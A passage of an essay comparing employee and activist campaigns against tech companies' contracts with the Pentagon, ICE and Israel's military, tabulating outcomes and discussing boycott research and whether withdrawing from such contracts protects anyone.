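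The Pentagon also kept Google's algorithms. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that another company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon had also stepped in, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. Palantir built the software platform that became the center of the program. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, doubts that Palantir simply "took over" from Google, because public records don't show what Amazon and Microsoft went on doing.

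Google's departure may have slowed Maven for a year or two but did not stop it. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million, to more than $1 billion (DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025)). American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

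Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. The company dropped the language on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, signed its prototype deal with the Pentagon that year, and in April 2026 agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal, and the count later reached about a thousand, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). A thousand is about one in 200 of Alphabet's employees. Google replied that it "proudly" works with the military.

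A former Google employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining power. She added that Google had learned from 2018 and closed the internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that employees had used to organize. Google also had a new reason to resist its employees' demands. In 2018 it could let a contract expire without penalty, but by April 2026 the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for insisting on limits.

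### Two companies that sold software to ICE

Chef, a Seattle company, made software that automatically sets up and updates large numbers of servers. ICE paid it $95,500 a year, according to Business Insider's *IT automation startup Chef says it will not renew its contract*. That was about 0.14 percent of Chef's recurring revenue a year later, which was reportedly above $70 million, according to PrivSource's *Progress Acquires Chef for $220M* (2020).

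In September 2019 the activist Shanley Kane publicized Chef's contract with ICE on Twitter, The Daily Dot reported. Seth Vargo, a former Chef employee, then discovered that ICE was using a product that contained code he had written. He told Motherboard that he "could not be complicit". On 19 September he took his code offline, and systems at some of Chef's customers broke.

Chef's chief executive, Barry Crist, stood by the contract that day. In *Chef's Position on Customer Engagement in the Public and Private Sectors* (Crist, 2019), he told employees that the decision was "not about contract value" and that Chef should not pick which government agencies to serve. Four days later Chef reversed its position and said it would complete its contracts with ICE and Customs and Border Protection but not renew them. It also said it would give charities as much as the two contracts had brought in that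 year.

Crist credited employees who had argued for the change for a year. They may well have persuaded him that it was right, but he acted only after the outage. Most campaigns lack leverage comparable to Vargo's, and his use of it harmed customers who had no connection with ICE.

ICE probably did not lose the software. Crist had announced earlier that year that all of Chef's products would be open source, so ICE could have kept running the code without a contract, though without Chef's support. In September 2020, at about the time the contracts were due to run out, the software company Progress agreed to buy Chef (Gupta, 2020, *Progress and Chef*). No public statement from Progress about the promise has surfaced, so it is unclear whether the promise was kept.

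GitHub, a San Francisco company owned by Microsoft, runs a service where programmers store code and work on it together. ICE had bought a version that runs on the agency's own servers. GitHub (2019) told employees in October that the sale had gone through a reseller and brought in less than $200,000, and that the company could not see what ICE did with the product. GitHub offered to donate $500,000 to groups that help immigrants.

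GitHub employees answered with an open letter demanding that the company cancel its contract with ICE, and some Microsoft employees circulated a letter in support (Bergen and Bass, *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub’s ICE Contract*, 2019). In November the Tech Workers Coalition, later one of the groups behind the CloseAI rally, set up a giant cage outside GitHub's annual user conference in San Francisco. By then at least five employees had quit and at least four speakers had withdrawn, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Microsoft-owned GitHub is under pressure for its work with ICE* (2019). GitHub kept the contract. Of the earlier campaigns, this one most resembles the DevDay rally, because both involved ICE, the Tech Workers Coalition and a software conference in San Francisco.

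GitHub knew more about ICE's use of its product than it had first told employees. The Los Angeles Times' *GitHub is trying to quell employee anger over its ICE contract* (2019) reported that two weeks after the first message, chief operating officer Erica Brescia wrote that support requests suggested ICE's deportation division was among the users. She also argued that cutting ICE off could hurt immigrants, because poor technology leads to lost case files and the deportation of the wrong people. Raices, a Texas legal aid group for immigrants, denied that nonprofits wanted better technology for ICE.

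Microsoft's ownership of GitHub probably explains why GitHub kept its contract when Chef gave in. Both contracts were tiny, so money doesn't explain the difference. Microsoft had ICE contracts worth more than $8 million, and GitHub said it followed Microsoft's policy on government customers. If GitHub had canceled, Microsoft's employees would have asked why their own company hadn't done the same.

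### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft made its own concession six years later, to different campaigners. The Israeli military was one of its most important customers. The Associated Press saw a document describing a three-year, $133 million contract between Microsoft and Israel's defense ministry that began in 2021. That is about $44 million a year, less than 0.02% of Microsoft's 2025 revenue.

No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service, was a group of current and former employees who wanted the company to stop selling cloud and AI services to the Israeli military. Microsoft fired two of its organizers in October 2024 over a lunchtime vigil. Microsoft (2025) published a statement on the dispute in May 2025. The company had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict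 zones* (2026).

On 6 August The Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

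Smith based the decision on Microsoft's terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. These grounds were much narrower than the campaigners' demand and let Microsoft keep the ministry as a customer. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups pressed Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses.

The influence of the protests is hard to separate from that of the press. Israel Hayom (2025) credited employees, investors and human rights groups, and protests at Microsoft's headquarters had escalated in August. The New Arab reported that about a dozen employees lost their jobs or were arrested over the protests. But Microsoft had faced demonstrations for more than a year without cutting off any services. The Guardian's report gave it evidence that a customer had broken a specific rule. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft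 could not get, since the company does not read its customers' data.

Unit 8200 kept its recordings by moving them out of the Dutch data center within days of the article, and it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted. Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* also reported that the data was gone before Microsoft cut the service. Analysts quoted by Israel Hayom expected the unit to work less efficiently for a while but not to lose the capability.

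The concession has lasted so far. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the findings unchanged. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, date the summary to 4 June 2026. In it, Microsoft also promised stricter review of national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees to report misuse. The ministry remains a customer. The Decoder reported that the ministry plans to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, after moving much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google.

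This case also involved OpenAI. The Associated Press found that the Israeli military had heavily used OpenAI's models, which it bought through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with Israel's military, which is compatible with the AP's finding.

| Company | Value of the contract | Who applied pressure | What the company gave up | Did the customer lose the capability? | Did the concession last? |
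|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | $9 million, with hopes of $250 million a year | Employees, academics | Renewal; AI for weapons | No, other companies continued the work | Until February 2025 |
| Chef, 2019 | $95,500 a year | Activists, employees, a former employee | Renewal | Probably not, since the code was open | Unknown after the 2020 sale |
| GitHub, 2019 | Under $200,000 | Employees, activists, conference speakers | Nothing, but it donated $500,000 | No | Not applicable |
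| Microsoft, 2025 | $133 million over three years, of which it cut only a part | Press, employees, investors, rights groups | Some storage and AI services | No, the unit moved its data | Yes, as of June 2026 |

### Research on boycotts and protests

The best-known study to compare many pressure campaigns is the sociologist Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). King collected well over a hundred boycotts of American companies that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005, and recorded whether each company conceded anything. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got more press coverage, and when their reputation or sales had already been falling. King has said elsewhere that about a quarter of the boycotts that reach the national press win some concession.

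The importance of coverage suggests that executives respond more to the threat to their company's reputation than to lost sales. Sales often barely change. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) studied purchases of Goya foods in 2020, after the company's chief executive praised President Trump. Opponents called for a boycott, and supporters urged people to buy more. Sales rose by 22 percent, then returned to normal within three weeks.

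OpenAI fits only part of King's pattern. The Pentagon deal brought it a lot of bad press, but its revenue was growing quickly. King and Sarah Soule (2007) also found, in a study of protests from 1962 to 1990, that share prices fell less when the company had already received heavy press coverage. Reporters write about OpenAI every day, so investors and customers may learn little from another protest.

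Companies can also answer a boycott without conceding. *Keeping Up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) examined 221 boycotts and found that the targets publicized their good works more afterward, especially when media coverage was heavy. GitHub's donation fits this pattern.

*Blacklisted Businesses* (McDonnell and Werner, 2016) found that after a boycott, companies won fewer federal contracts and politicians returned more of their donations. Officials apparently did not want to be associated with a company in trouble. This may not apply to OpenAI, because its critics object that it gave the Pentagon what the Pentagon asked for.

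### The campaigns nobody remembers

Even King's success rate is probably too high for campaigns in general, because he could study only boycotts that had reached a national newspaper. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 campaigns, newspapers might report 100, of which 25 win something, while only 10 of the other 900 do. A researcher who relied on newspapers would find a success rate of 25 percent, although the real rate would be 3.5 percent.

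The link between coverage and success is similarly hard to interpret. Coverage may push companies to concede, but reporters may prefer to write about campaigns that already look likely to win.

The campaigns against Google, Chef and Microsoft are well known partly because the companies made concessions. Few people would think of the campaigns at Amazon and Wayfair as models. In June 2018, the month Google dropped Maven, 500 Amazon employees asked their company to stop selling facial recognition to the government, but it did not. A year later, employees of the furniture seller Wayfair walked out over the sale of beds to immigration detention centers.

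Whether a campaign counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to the police in 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so a study that ended in 2019 would have recorded the employees' campaign as a failure. A study that ended in 2024 would have recorded Google's weapons pledge as a lasting success, though Google later dropped it. A fairer test would list campaigns when they begin, before their outcomes are known, and follow each for years.

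### Whether another supplier steps in

Other companies took over the work on Maven after Google left, and Unit 8200 had somewhere else to store its recordings. Both cases support part of an argument that companies and their defenders often make, that if they refuse a contract, someone less careful will do the work. There is much less evidence that the replacements were less careful, since nobody can know how Google would have behaved if it had stayed.

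Some people think Google's withdrawal led to deaths. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. A Google engineer who had opposed the project complained that people who say such tools will save lives "don't really specify how". A system that flags people might have helped in Kabul, because an Air Force review found that the footage showed a child two minutes before the missile launch. But the operators' main mistake was to take an aid worker for a terrorist, and software that labels people and cars would not have corrected that. Maven's early detections were also wrong more than half the time.

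A careful supplier also makes a difference only if it can see and stop what the customer does. Under Google's 2026 agreement, the military "should not" use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, but Google has no veto. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google must even remove safeguards that block anything lawful the government wants to do. If he is right, Google's good intentions offer little protection, and little would be lost if the Pentagon switched to a less careful supplier.

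A supplier's refusal can still disrupt the customer's work, depending on how hard the supplier is to replace. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said that connecting a new model to classified systems took a lot of work and that the department had depended on one AI supplier, which he promised would never happen again. Several companies' models are now approved for those networks, so OpenAI's departure would disrupt the Pentagon less than Anthropic's did.

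Some employees would refuse even if refusing changed nothing. Vargo objected to his own part in what ICE did, and knowing that ICE could get similar code elsewhere would not have reassured him. This is a consistent moral position and gives a person or company a reason to withdraw, but it doesn't show that withdrawing protects anyone.

### Who should set the limits

GitHub made the most careful case against refusing such contracts. It argued that voters elect the officials who set immigration policy but do not elect technology companies. A company that disliked what an agency did therefore ought to oppose the policy in public, in court or through donations, "and not to unplug technology services." GitHub added that Microsoft had never demanded to know what people write in Word.

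Crist made a similar argument on the day of Chef's outage. When he changed his mind, he wrote that he had hoped the usual checks and balances would end family separation, but they had not. The weakness in this reasoning is that people on every side believe the system has failed when it produces a policy they hate. A company could use the same reasoning to justify arming the police only in cities whose voters it agreed with.

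A better answer is that a company does not govern by declining to sell. ICE could still enforce the law without Chef, and could buy from Chef's competitors. Smith wrote of the Israeli case that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like any company, it decides what to offer its customers.

This answer works only while the government has other suppliers. If only one company made a model good enough for a vital military task, its refusal would amount to a veto over elected officials, and GitHub's argument would be strongest. But refusing would also change the most in that case. A company cannot consistently argue both that its refusal would be pointless because rivals will step in and that it would override the voters' choice.

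GitHub's argument also assumes that the people affected can vote. Most immigrants ICE detains are not citizens, and Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in the elections that help determine who becomes Israel's defense minister. Both groups depend on courts, sympathetic voters and, occasionally, a supplier's terms of service for protection.
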